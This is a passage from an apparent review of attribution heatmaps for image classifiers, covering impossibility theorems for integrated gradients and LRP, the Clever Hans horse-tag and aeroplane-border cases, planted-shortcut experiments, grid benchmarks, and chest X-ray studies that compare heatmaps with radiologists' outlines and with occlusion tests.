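Bilodeau and colleagues prove how well this works for the question about spurious features. Suppose the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input, and let ε be the scale of variation that counts as a real dependence. Then there is a test with n evaluations of the model that has

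specificity = 1 and sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

The specificity is perfect because a feature that has no effect never changes the output. With L = 10, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the term in brackets is 0.8, so 10 evaluations give a sensitivity of 89% and 20 give 99%. This takes little computation compared with integrated gradients, which needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations according to Sundararajan and colleagues.

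This comparison is too favorable to querying, though, because integrated gradients scores every pixel at once. The number of evaluations querying needs also rises quickly when the output can change abruptly. With L = 1,000, a sensitivity of 90% takes about 1,150 evaluations for one feature. Testing each of the 150,000 or so brightness values in a typical photograph would take over 170 million. For most trained networks, nobody knows a tight value of L, so the formula gives no usable guarantee.

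Querying therefore suits someone who already has a suspicion. An auditor who thinks a classifier reacts to a watermark can treat the whole watermark as one feature, vary its brightness and watch the score. Someone without a suspicion may still get decent ideas about what to query from a heatmap, even if it is unreliable as evidence.

### How far the theorem reaches LRP

The theorem assumes attributions depend only on the input and the function the network computes. LRP works with the network's internal connections, so whether the theorem applies to it depends on which propagation rule is used.

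On ReLU networks, the basic rule equals gradient times input. The rule is linear, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. But it is not complete in a network with biases, because the biases can absorb most of the class score. In a network without biases, the rule is complete for a black baseline. The proof still fails there, because doubling every input of such a network doubles its output, so the network can't represent most of the models in the table.

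The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the basic rule, whose output also contains the information needed for recourse. Dividing a pixel's relevance by its brightness (if that isn't zero) gives the exact slope at the image, which would be 1 for f and −1 for g. But the slope may hold only for tiny changes, which is the shattering problem again.

Some versions of LRP leave the biases out of the split so that the pixels add up to the class score. The map then depends on how someone happened to build the network. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks with the same output for every input:

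ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both networks output 1, and integrated gradients assigns 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both. If the basic rule gives the biases no share, it assigns 1.5 and −0.5 in one network but 2 and −1 in the other. If it gives them a share, the inputs get 3 and −1 in both networks, but these add up to 2 instead of 1. So a user of the basic rule has to give up either the correct total or independence from how the network is built.

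The z-plus rule conserves relevance but is not linear. In the two-input network used earlier, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂) and the output is h₁ − h₂. At the input (1, 2), z-plus gives (1, 2) for h₁ alone and (1, 0) for h₂ alone. Linearity would require the output's attribution to be the difference, (0, 2), but z-plus gives (0.67, 1.33).

It also depends on how the network is constructed. When inputs are brightness values, which are never negative, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂) equals x₁. Yet at (1, 2), z-plus assigns two thirds of the relevance to x₂, which has no effect on the output.

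The theorem does not cover z-plus, but the same kind of failure is easy to construct for z-plus. At (1, 2), the two-input network and a simpler one with output ⅔ ReLU(x₁ + x₂) both output 2 and have the same z-plus map, (0.67, 1.33). A small increase in x₁ lowers the original network's output, with a slope of −1, but raises the simpler network's output, with a slope of 0.67. Any test that uses only the map must treat the two networks alike, so its sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1 for any class that contains both, as with integrated gradients.

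### How defenders of attribution reply

Some papers overstate the theorem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. Sarpong and Commey write that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. But integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both completeness and linearity. The theorem limits what a user can infer from such attributions, and only for certain questions.

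One reply is that those are the wrong questions to ask of an attribution. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) separates local attributions, which describe the effect of tiny changes around the input, from global ones, which describe a feature's effect compared with a baseline. Its example models an investor's capital in ten years as C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. The local attributions are 1.05 and 10. If the investor puts 100 into the first investment and 5 into the second, the global attributions are 105 and 50. The first investment then accounts for more of the final capital, although an extra dollar would add more if put into the second.

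On this view, 1 is the correct attribution for both f and g, because in both models the pixel accounts for the whole rise from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for completeness with such uses in mind, for example a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit features, where the amounts themselves matter. I find this reply sound, but it concedes a lot, because people who look at a heatmap often want to know what would happen if the image were a little different, and they rarely want a comparison with a black image.

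Another reply is that the theorem describes the worst case, and a trained model may be better behaved. In the one-pixel example, suppose we know that the slope never changes faster than c per unit of brightness. An attribution of 1 means that the average slope between black and white is 1, so the slope at the white end must be at least 1 − c/2. If c is below 2, the output must be rising there. For g, c is 4 and the bound is −1, which is g's slope there.

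*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves a related result for models with many features. Suppose a method is complete and linear, assigns zero to features that never affect the output, and changes its attributions only a little when the model changes a little. Its attributions then equal the gradient times the difference between input and baseline, plus a remainder that shrinks as the model gets closer to linear and is zero for a linear model. But the bound on the remainder grows with the number of features, and with 150,000 brightness values it guarantees very little unless the classifier is almost perfectly linear.

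Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that completeness is too restrictive and propose keeping only linearity. They define attributions for functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside, and build the attributions of other models from those. In the version they work through, a feature's attribution is the model's average output when that feature stays fixed and the others vary. This removes the need for a baseline but doesn't answer the local question. With one pixel there is nothing else to vary, so the attributions, f(1) = 1 and g(1) = 1, are still the same.

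Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) go further in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the set of models that agree with a known prediction to a less complex set. A set's complexity is roughly how well its models can fit random labels. For differentiable functions in general, even the exact gradient is uninformative, because a function can do almost anything a short distance from the input. The gradient becomes informative if the model has small slopes and little curvature, or if there is a guarantee that the explanation also holds for nearby inputs.

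Their proofs deal with tabular data, but the gradient result is a reason for caution about the basic rule of LRP, because its exact slopes are of little use without a guarantee of how far from the input they hold. They also note a parallel in image classification, where gradients tend to look noisy in ordinary networks and easier to understand in networks trained to resist small changes to the input.

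Sarpong and Commey recommend that studies report the baseline, the path, the propagation rule and other choices along with the map. This would tell readers which question a heatmap addresses, a clear improvement on current practice. But it wouldn't help anyone tell f from g, because their baseline and path are the same.

### Correlated pixels

Caraker and colleagues prove another impossibility result, about ranking features by their overall importance, mostly in tabular data, when developers retrain a model with different random seeds. If two features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rely on either one. No ranking can then reflect what each model relies on, stay the same after retraining and order every feature.

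Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so something similar probably happens with images. Two equally accurate dog classifiers might rely on different patches of the same lawn, and their heatmaps could disagree even if both were faithful. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions over at least 25 retrained models and accepting ties. An averaged heatmap would describe what the training procedure tends to produce, but an auditor usually has to judge the one classifier a hospital has installed.

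Scoring regions instead of single pixels looks more promising. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features cannot represent even some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, whereas attributions to groups can. But the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues still applies to regions, because t could also be the brightness of a whole region.

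## Developers looking for shortcuts: horse photographs and planted cues

A heatmap can suggest what to test even when it is unreliable as proof. In LRP's best-known success, heatmaps highlighted a small text tag in the corner of some horse photographs, and tests with edited photographs then confirmed that a classifier relied on it.

### The tag in the corner

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues, 2016) extended LRP to Fisher-vector classifiers, an older type of image classifier that is not a neural network. It compared one with a neural network on the 20 classes of Pascal VOC. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined the same two classifiers in more depth.

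A Fisher-vector classifier measures the directions of edges in many small, overlapping patches and records how these measurements differ from 256 typical patterns. It does this for the whole photograph, three strips of it and each quarter, then joins the results into one list of numbers. The score for a class is a weighted sum of these numbers.

The two classifiers were almost equally good at recognizing horses. Their average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks photographs with the object above those without it, was 80.45% for the Fisher-vector classifier and 81.60% for the network. Averaged over all 20 classes, the scores were 59.99% and 72.12%, so the near tie on horses looks odd in hindsight.

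The network's heatmap marked the horse and its rider, while the Fisher-vector heatmap was strongest in the lower left corner, on a tag naming the source of the photograph. The researchers then checked the data and found such tags in about a fifth of the horse photographs, which came from one online collection of horse pictures. Researchers had used the dataset as a benchmark for years without noticing them. Accuracy could not reveal the problem because the test photographs had the tags too.

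The researchers then removed the tag from a photograph of a horse. The Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher-vector classifier detected a horse. These are single examples, but across the test set this classifier also found a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged photographs than in untagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the network.

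Lapuschkin and colleagues call this a "Clever Hans" strategy, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. The Fisher-vector classifier relied on a similar shortcut for boats, which it recognised by the water below them. The boats themselves often counted as evidence against the class because they hid the water. The classifier labelled a shipwreck on land an aeroplane.

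The researchers suggest two reasons for the difference between the classifiers. The Fisher-vector classifier has separate weights for each part of the photograph, so it can easily learn a cue that always appears in the same corner. The network had already learned from the much larger ImageNet collection, including its zebras and sorrel horses, before training on Pascal VOC.

The heatmaps alone are weaker evidence about the network than about the other classifier. The researchers made the network's heatmaps with the alpha-beta rule, using α = 2 and β = −1 in every layer. Sixt and colleagues later found that maps made with this rule, among others, are nearly independent of a network's upper layers, so such a map could outline a horse whatever those layers did with it. The evidence that the network ignored the tag comes from its output, which stayed the same when the tag was removed.

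The resolution of the maps also affected what the researchers could see. LRP spread each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels, so the Fisher-vector maps showed coarse blobs, which were enough to find a tag in a corner. *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2016) presented finer maps of the same classifier. One map, of a photograph of a dog in snow, showed that the classifier reacted to black pebbles that looked like eyes.

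### Sorting heatmaps by the thousand

Finding the tag took people who looked through heatmaps one at a time. To search a whole dataset, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps so that a person has to inspect only a few from each group. It works on one class at a time:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every photograph of the class.
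2. Shrink each heatmap to the same small grid, here 20 by 20 cells.
3. Link each heatmap to the few others that resemble it most.
4. Look for groups that have many links inside them and few links to the rest.

The last step uses a matrix, L = D − W. W contains the strength of the link between each pair of heatmaps, and D lists each heatmap's total link strength on its diagonal. The number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of completely separate groups. For example, suppose there are four heatmaps, with A linked to B and C linked to D, each with strength 1. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins B to C, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. Strictly speaking, there is now only one group, but the jump after the second eigenvalue still shows that the data has two main parts. The researchers used a normalised version of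 L and looked for such jumps.

The analysis found four groups among the Fisher-vector classifier's horse heatmaps. One group marked the horse and rider, and another marked the hurdles at show-jumping events. The other two marked the source tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. Neither the network's heatmaps nor the photographs themselves formed these groups, so the groups came from how the Fisher-vector classifier made its decisions.

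The researchers already knew about the tag, so this was mainly a check on the method. Their new finding was about how the neural network classified aeroplanes.

### The aeroplane's border

The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded photographs by repeating the pixels at their edges. Most aeroplane photographs show a lot of sky, so this usually added plain blue bands at the top and bottom. SpRAy found a separate group of aeroplane heatmaps in which these bands were highly relevant. The researchers had missed this pattern when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

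They tested the suspicion by making the photographs square in five other ways. On average, every alternative lowered the aeroplane score. Random noise in the bands lowered it most, and plain sky blue much less. In photographs of other things, bands of a suitable plain colour raised the aeroplane score, more so at the top and bottom than at the sides. So the network did use the bands, but it probably did not depend on them heavily, because most of the relevance in aeroplane photographs was still on the aeroplane.

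This case is stronger evidence for heatmaps than the horse case because careful people had overlooked the border, and changing the input confirmed its effect. But the grouping compares heatmaps cell by cell, so it suits shortcuts that stay in one place. A tag whose position varied between photographs might not form a group.

A heatmap can also help rule out a false suspicion. The network found a larger share of the horses in photographs with hurdles. That difference alone might suggest that it used the hurdles, but horses photographed in mid-jump also tend to face the camera and fill a tall, narrow part of the frame. The network's heatmaps marked the horse and the rider's knees but not the hurdle. Painting out the hurdles would have been a more convincing test, given the LRP rule used.

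### Shortcuts planted on purpose

Success stories do not show how often heatmaps miss a shortcut, because people cannot report shortcuts they failed to find. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore planted shortcuts themselves in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Their example is an engineer who receives a finished classifier for knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag.

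They trained networks on three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and naming dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To check that a network had learned this shortcut, they added the same signal to test images that the network had assigned to other classes. The network counted as a shortcut network if more than 85% of those images switched to the shortcut's class. A network counted as normal only if fewer than 10% switched, for every class and all three signals.

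They tested gradient saliency, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, but not LRP. They compared pairs of heatmaps with SSIM, the measure of structural similarity used in the randomisation tests. As a rule of thumb, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The results for the tag on hand X-rays were:

| Comparison | Gradient saliency | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
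|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut network against normal network, both on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Shortcut network against normal network, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

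The top row represents a developer who already suspects the tag and looks at images that contain it. The heatmaps mark the tag in these images, but with the blurred background the same comparison gave only 0.13 to 0.35 across all methods and tasks. A coloured overlay is poorly suited to showing a shortcut that is a change in texture over a large area.

The second row is more worrying because it suggests that heatmaps can mark the tag even when the network ignores it. On the dog photographs, gradient saliency scored 0.76 for the normal network and 0.71 for the shortcut network, so the normal network appeared to rely on the tag slightly more. SSIM may exaggerate this, since matching blank areas also raise the score. Even so, a bright spot on a tag is weak evidence that the classifier uses the tag until someone removes it and runs the classifier again.

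The bottom row represents a developer who sees only images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps give no warning in this situation. That is very plausible, since a map cannot highlight a tag that isn't there, but the numbers are not the best evidence for it. By the researchers' own rule of thumb, 0.37 is weak similarity, so the two networks' maps did differ. Separately trained networks may produce different maps anyway, so we would need to compare two normal networks to know whether 0.37 is unusual. A developer who has only the shortcut network has no second set of maps to compare.

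The horse case is consistent with this result. Nobody suspected the source tag, but the researchers looked at photographs that contained it. If a fifth of the photographs in a class carry a tag, someone who inspects ten at random has an 89% chance of seeing it. If only 1% carry it, the chance is about 10%. Heatmaps can therefore reveal an unsuspected shortcut if it is visible, confined to a small area and common in the images inspected. The experiment tested developers in cases where one of these conditions was not met.

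The 2022 paper *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* is more optimistic. According to its subtitle, some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations, and the paper proposes a way to compare explanation methods of every type on that task.

### What people concluded from the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge the dog classifiers. Each participant rated how likely they were to recommend a classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group that the classifier might rely on an irrelevant signal and told the other group nothing.

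Some participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. Others saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user has defined with example images, such as "floppy ears" or "hospital tag". A third kind of explanation listed the training images that had most influenced a prediction. A control condition showed only the predictions. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Shortcut network, warning |
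|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, heatmaps lowered the median rating of the shortcut network from 4 to 3. That is the middle of the scale, and a defective classifier should get a 1 or a 2. With a warning, the median among participants with heatmaps was still 3. Only a warning together with TCAV brought the median down to 2.

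It is unclear how well this result applies to professional developers. Only 51 of the 200 participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the subject. Unlike the researchers in the horse-photograph study, the participants also could not edit an image and run the classifier again.

TCAV can only test concepts that someone has already thought of. When Adebayo and colleagues tested only ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist or the finger joints, the results did not distinguish shortcut networks from normal ones. A related method, ACE, cuts images into segments and automatically proposes these as concepts, but it isolated the planted tag in only 25% of examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

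Based on these results, they advise developers who want to confirm a suspected shortcut with a heatmap to use images that contain the shortcut and compute the map for the class it is supposed to indicate. A map for another class may show nothing.

### Grids with a known answer

A planted tag shows what a classifier depends on, but not exactly how much each pixel contributed. Researchers can be more certain that a pixel contributed nothing if they build the network so that the pixel cannot affect the output. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) did this with grids of four photographs in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, which extends their earlier conference paper. They used only ImageNet photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence and computed 2,000 heatmaps per method in each of three settings.

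**GridPG** (the grid pointing game) shows the network four photographs of different classes as one image. The score of a heatmap for one class is

L = positive attribution in that class's cell / positive attribution in the whole grid

A perfect map scores 1 and an evenly coloured one scores ¼. But the whole grid can affect the class score. If two cells contain different breeds of dog, the network may use one dog as evidence for the other's breed, and a faithful heatmap would then mark both and score below 1.

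DiFull removes this doubt by processing each photograph separately and giving each cell its own output. Any attribution outside an output's own cell is then certainly wrong. Because the other cells aren't connected to that output, DiFull, unlike a deletion test, doesn't require choosing a replacement for missing pixels. The top left and bottom right cells show the same class, to catch methods that mark everything resembling the class.

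**DiPart** is a compromise in which the network processes the grid as one image, but each output uses only the part of the last convolutional layer that corresponds to its own cell. Some information still leaks across cell borders.

The researchers also noticed that people usually compare methods unfairly. Grad-CAM normally explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, while integrated gradients explains all of it. They therefore ran each method at several depths. The main results for VGG19 and ResNet152, two convolutional networks, were:

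| Method | GridPG, whole network | GridPG, last convolutional layer | DiFull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Poor, close to an even spread | Good, similar to Grad-CAM | Nearly perfect |
| Grad-CAM | Poor | Good | Marks both photographs of the repeated class |
| RISE | Poor | Poor | Noisy in about half the maps |
| LRP with z-plus in most convolutional layers | Good | Good | Nearly perfect |

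DiPart gave similar results to DiFull, except that the leaks lowered scores closer to the input. Grad-CAM's apparent advantage over integrated gradients on GridPG mostly disappeared when both methods explained the same part of the network.

A small example reproduces Grad-CAM's mistake on DiFull. Suppose a feature map for dog faces has the value 5 in the top left and bottom right cells and 0 in the other two. The output for the top left photograph uses only the top left cell, so the gradient is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages the gradient to 0.25 and multiplies the whole feature map by it, which gives 1.25 in both dog cells. Gradient times input multiplies cell by cell, which gives 5 in the top left cell and 0 in the bottom right. A developer with two similar objects in one photograph therefore can't use Grad-CAM to tell which one the classifier used.

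The near-perfect scores on DiFull are weaker evidence than they seem, because a disconnected pixel has a gradient of zero and any method that multiplies by the gradient therefore passes automatically. The conference paper, *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, acknowledges that the test also cannot measure whether a map is correct inside the right cell.

### One setting decides LRP's rank

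LRP was the best method overall in these tests, and the only one in the table that did well on GridPG at every depth. Rao and colleagues used the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers, a special rule in the first convolutional layer and z-plus in the other convolutional layers. They think this configuration did well because z-plus favours positive contributions and the score counts only positive attribution.

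They then replaced z-plus with the gamma rule and tried γ = 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.25, and the results changed a lot. At γ = 0, LRP is close to gradient times input, which did poorly when used to explain the whole network. At very high γ, it matches the z-plus configuration that came first. So "LRP" can do very well or badly on the same network and photographs, depending on the γ the user picks.

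The highest-scoring setting is also unsuitable for some purposes. The grid test measures whether a map highlights the right area, but not whether the details within that area are correct, and the randomisation tests show that composite LRP maps are weak on those details. A developer can reasonably use such a map to find out whether a classifier relies on the tag or the horse, but not which part of the horse affected the result.

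Even the nearly perfect DiFull score depends on how the network is built. Rao and colleagues point out that someone could build a network with exactly the same outputs but in which LRP sends relevance through the disconnected cells. Z-plus did the same on a small scale when it assigned relevance to the irrelevant x₂ in ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂).

### What an auditor cannot take for granted

Besides heatmaps, the people who found the source tag and the padded border had the classifier and its training images. They could compute maps for a whole dataset and edit any photograph to see what changed. They also knew how the images had been prepared. An outsider who saw a bright band above an aeroplane might take it for real sky, not knowing that software had added it.

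An auditor may have only some of this, and must also consider that the supplier wants the system to pass. A supplier can alter a model's heatmaps without changing its predictions, so heatmaps that the supplier chose or computed can't show that a classifier is free of shortcuts, however sensible they look. This is true even if the supplier is honest, because an ordinary choice of γ can change a heatmap.

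The auditor's best protection is to repeat the test that confirmed the horse case, which was to paste a tag onto a picture of a car and run the classifier again. This requires permission to submit images and see the scores, but no heatmap or access to the weights. However, the auditor doesn't know which tag to paste. To form a suspicion, they need a sample of the training images, a description of how the supplier prepared them, and enough access to compute heatmaps on images they choose.

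## Chest X-ray heatmaps against radiologists' markings and causal tests

Researchers can check a heatmap of a chest X-ray by measuring how well it matches a radiologist's outline of the disease. The outline shows where the disease is, but the classifier may have used something else in the image to detect it. Several studies from 2026 therefore also hide parts of the X-ray, or swap it for another patient's, and check whether the classifier's output changes.

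### The CheXlocalize benchmark

The best-known comparison is CheXlocalize, which Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and colleagues published in 2022. They trained convolutional networks on CheXpert, a set of 224,316 chest X-rays, and tested seven heatmap methods: Grad-CAM, the related Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion and LRP. They tested these on ten findings, including enlarged hearts, fluid around the lungs, and support devices such as pacemakers and tubes.

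Two radiologists outlined the findings in a test set of 668 X-rays. Three others then outlined the same findings independently, which gave the researchers a human score to set beside the heatmaps' scores. They used two measures:

- **Intersection over union** is the area inside both the outline and the heatmap's highlighted region, divided by the area inside at least one of them.
- **Hit rate** is the share of cases in which the heatmap's brightest pixel lies inside the outline.

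Suppose a radiologist's outline covers 100 small squares, the heatmap's highlighted region covers 200, and they share 60. The intersection over union is 60/240, or 0.25, which looks poor. The same heatmap still scores a hit if its brightest pixel is in one of the shared squares.

Grad-CAM on DenseNet121, a common convolutional network, generally did best, but its average overlap was 24.0% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29.4% lower. The gaps were widest for lung lesions, at 76.2% for overlap and 65.9% for hit rate. Grad-CAM's overlap was higher than the radiologists' on two findings, collapsed lung tissue and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), but its hit rate was not significantly higher on any.

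Overlap is a harsh standard because the radiologists often drew different borders themselves. Their best average overlap with the reference outlines was 0.72, for enlarged hearts. Hit rate is probably fairer, since it only measures whether the map and the radiologist point to the same place.

The maps did worst on small, elongated and irregular abnormalities. Low resolution may explain part of this. Grad-CAM's 14-by-14 grid covers an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell is more than 140 pixels across. When a disease appeared in several places, the map often merged these areas into one large blob.

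LRP's maps were so finely speckled that the researchers blurred them before measuring overlap. LRP's localisation depends heavily on the choice of rule and γ, so this result applies only to the configuration tested.

Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* presented the study as a warning against relying on heatmaps in the clinic. Heatmaps from newer classifiers still locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) applied Grad-CAM to 520 CheXpert findings. The heatmap's brightest point fell inside the radiologists' region for 57.5% of findings with a DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists who marked a single point.

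The hit rate depended strongly on the finding. On X-rays from the hospital where the classifiers were trained, the DenseNet's map hit the enlarged heart in 96.4% of cases, but its hit rate over all findings was 48.7%. The heart is large and nearly always in the same place, so a map can hit it without containing much information about the particular patient.

### Two explanations for a miss

CheXlocalize's results for support devices show how hard it is to interpret a heatmap that misses the device. Given one X-ray with a device and one without, the classifier scored the one with the device higher about 97% of the time. Yet the heatmap's brightest pixel lay on the device in only 35.5% of cases.

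Perhaps the classifier did use the device and the heatmap failed to show it. Or perhaps the heatmap was right and revealed that the classifier used a shortcut. For example, patients with tubes are often X-rayed in bed, which changes the look of the whole image. Both could also be wrong, if the classifier used a shortcut and the heatmap marked some third area.

Saporta and colleagues acknowledged that their data could not separate these possibilities. They were most worried that a hospital might reject a sound classifier because of a bad heatmap.

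A heatmap that matches radiologists' markings is also ambiguous. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a commercial model that drafts radiology reports, with heatmaps based on attention and a version of LRP. On a public set of chest X-rays with radiologists' boxes, the model attended to the correct region in 90.2% of cases but gave the correct answer in only 61.2%. The company takes this as evidence that the maps reflect actual use of the image.

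That conclusion doesn't follow. The two percentages imply that in at least 29% of cases, a doctor would have seen a wrong answer beside a convincing map that marked the right place. The company also points out that the map changes when the question changes from pneumothorax (air around the lung) to rib fractures, but this would happen even if the model only highlighted the usual location of the condition named.

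*How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (2026) examined eight medical models that take both images and text, and found that their attention often missed the clinically relevant region. A general-purpose model's attention matched the relevant regions well on ordinary photographs. This suggests that medical images pose a particular difficulty, but more localisation scores can't settle whether the attention maps or the models are at fault.

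In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested 11 heatmap methods on six models. They edited the X-rays and kept only the cases in which the edits showed that the marked region had caused the model's answer. A heatmap that misses the region in such a case is wrong about the model, and the heatmaps often missed it. This design leaves out every case in which the model relied on something else, and those are the cases a developer or auditor most needs to find.

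### Hiding one patch at a time

In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) instead measured how much each part of the X-ray affected the answer, regardless of where the radiologists had drawn their boxes. They studied vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and produce a written answer. When the question is yes-or-no, such as "Is there cardiomegaly?" (an enlarged heart), the model acts as a classifier.

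The tests covered MedGemma-4B, an open medical model from Google, in its original form and in versions fine-tuned to answer consistently when someone rewords the question. They also covered LLaVA-RAD, which is built for radiology; Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model; and CheXagent-2-3b, which is built for chest X-rays. Two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers, a DenseNet121 and a ResNet50, served as controls.

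For MedGemma, the test divides the X-ray into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and works as follows:

1. Ask the question and record the margin m, which is how far the model's answer leads the alternative.
2. Fill one patch with mid-grey, ask again, and record the change, δ = m(original) − m(patch hidden).
3. Restore the patch and repeat this for each of the other 255.
4. Arrange the 256 values of δ in a causal map and compute its rank correlation with the heatmap.

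As an example of the comparison, suppose an image has four patches and the margin is 2.0. Hiding patches A, B, C and D one at a time changes the margin to 1.2, 1.8, 1.9 and 2.0. The values of δ are therefore 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so A matters most. If the model's attention is 10% on A, 20% on B, 40% on C and 30% on D, the rank correlation between attention and δ is −0.8, and the heatmap highlights A least.

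The real correlations were much weaker. These are the results on PadChest, a public collection with radiologists' boxes:

| Model | Correlation of attention with causal effect | Share of attention inside the box | Share of causal effect inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, original | −0.098 | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| MedGemma-4B, a few layers fine-tuned | −0.050 | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| MedGemma-4B, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 | 9.1% | 18.0% |
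| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 6.6% | 0.5% |

The negative correlations are statistically clear but so close to zero that attention contains almost no information about which patches matter. Saying that attention points away from the evidence would exaggerate the result. On a second collection, VinDr-CXR, the correlations for MedGemma were slightly positive, at 0.05 to 0.06, which is no more useful to a reader.

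Other heatmap methods also did poorly. When Sadanandan and Behzadan used the size of each effect regardless of its direction, integrated gradients, attention rollout and a product of gradients and attention all had correlations between −0.18 and −0.28 on the MedGemma models. RISE, which hides many random combinations of regions, had a correlation of about 0.01.

The last two columns help distinguish between the two explanations for a miss. In MedGemma, more of the causal effect lay inside the radiologist's box than the attention map suggested, so the map understated the model's use of the diseased area. But more than 80% of the effect lay outside the box, so the model also relied heavily on other parts of the image. Some of that may be legitimate, since judging whether a heart is enlarged means comparing it with the width of the chest.

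Qwen3-VL-8B had the opposite mismatch. About a fifth of its attention fell inside the box, but only 3% of the causal effect did. Its attention map therefore overstates how much the model relies on the area inside the box.

LLaVA-RAD's positive correlation is misleading because the attention map correlates with differences between patches' effects that are almost too small to matter. The model's answers agreed with its text-only answers 99.1% of the time, so hiding patches of the image had very little effect anywhere.

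CheXagent doesn't expose the attention values needed for a heatmap, so the researchers hid the radiologist's whole box and compared the effect with hiding a random region of the same size. On PadChest the difference was 0.038, too small to distinguish from zero. On VinDr-CXR it was 0.568 with grey filling and 0.692 with blurring. The same model can depend on the marked region in one collection of X-rays and not in another, so a hospital can't assume that a result from elsewhere applies to its own images.

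### How well the ordinary classifiers did

Sadanandan and Behzadan also compared heatmaps with the 643 public outlines from CheXlocalize. No method placed more than 22% of a vision-language model's heat inside the outline. The Grad-CAM maps for the two ordinary classifiers passed this part of the study because they matched the correct outlines significantly better than shuffled ones on every measure.

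Outlines are often small and heatmaps broad, so most of the heat will fall outside the outline even for a decent map. This makes the 22% ceiling less bad than it sounds. For one of the classifiers that passed, only 20.9% of the heat fell inside the outline. Its brightest point was inside in 37.5% of cases, compared with 51% for the best method on the fine-tuned MedGemma models.

Beating shuffled outlines is also a weak test. The best MedGemma configuration passed it on at least one measure for eight of the ten findings. The clearest localisation failure was on PadChest, where the original MedGemma's strongest attention covered the correct box less well than it covered boxes placed elsewhere on the same X-ray (3.7% against 4.2% to 5.2%).

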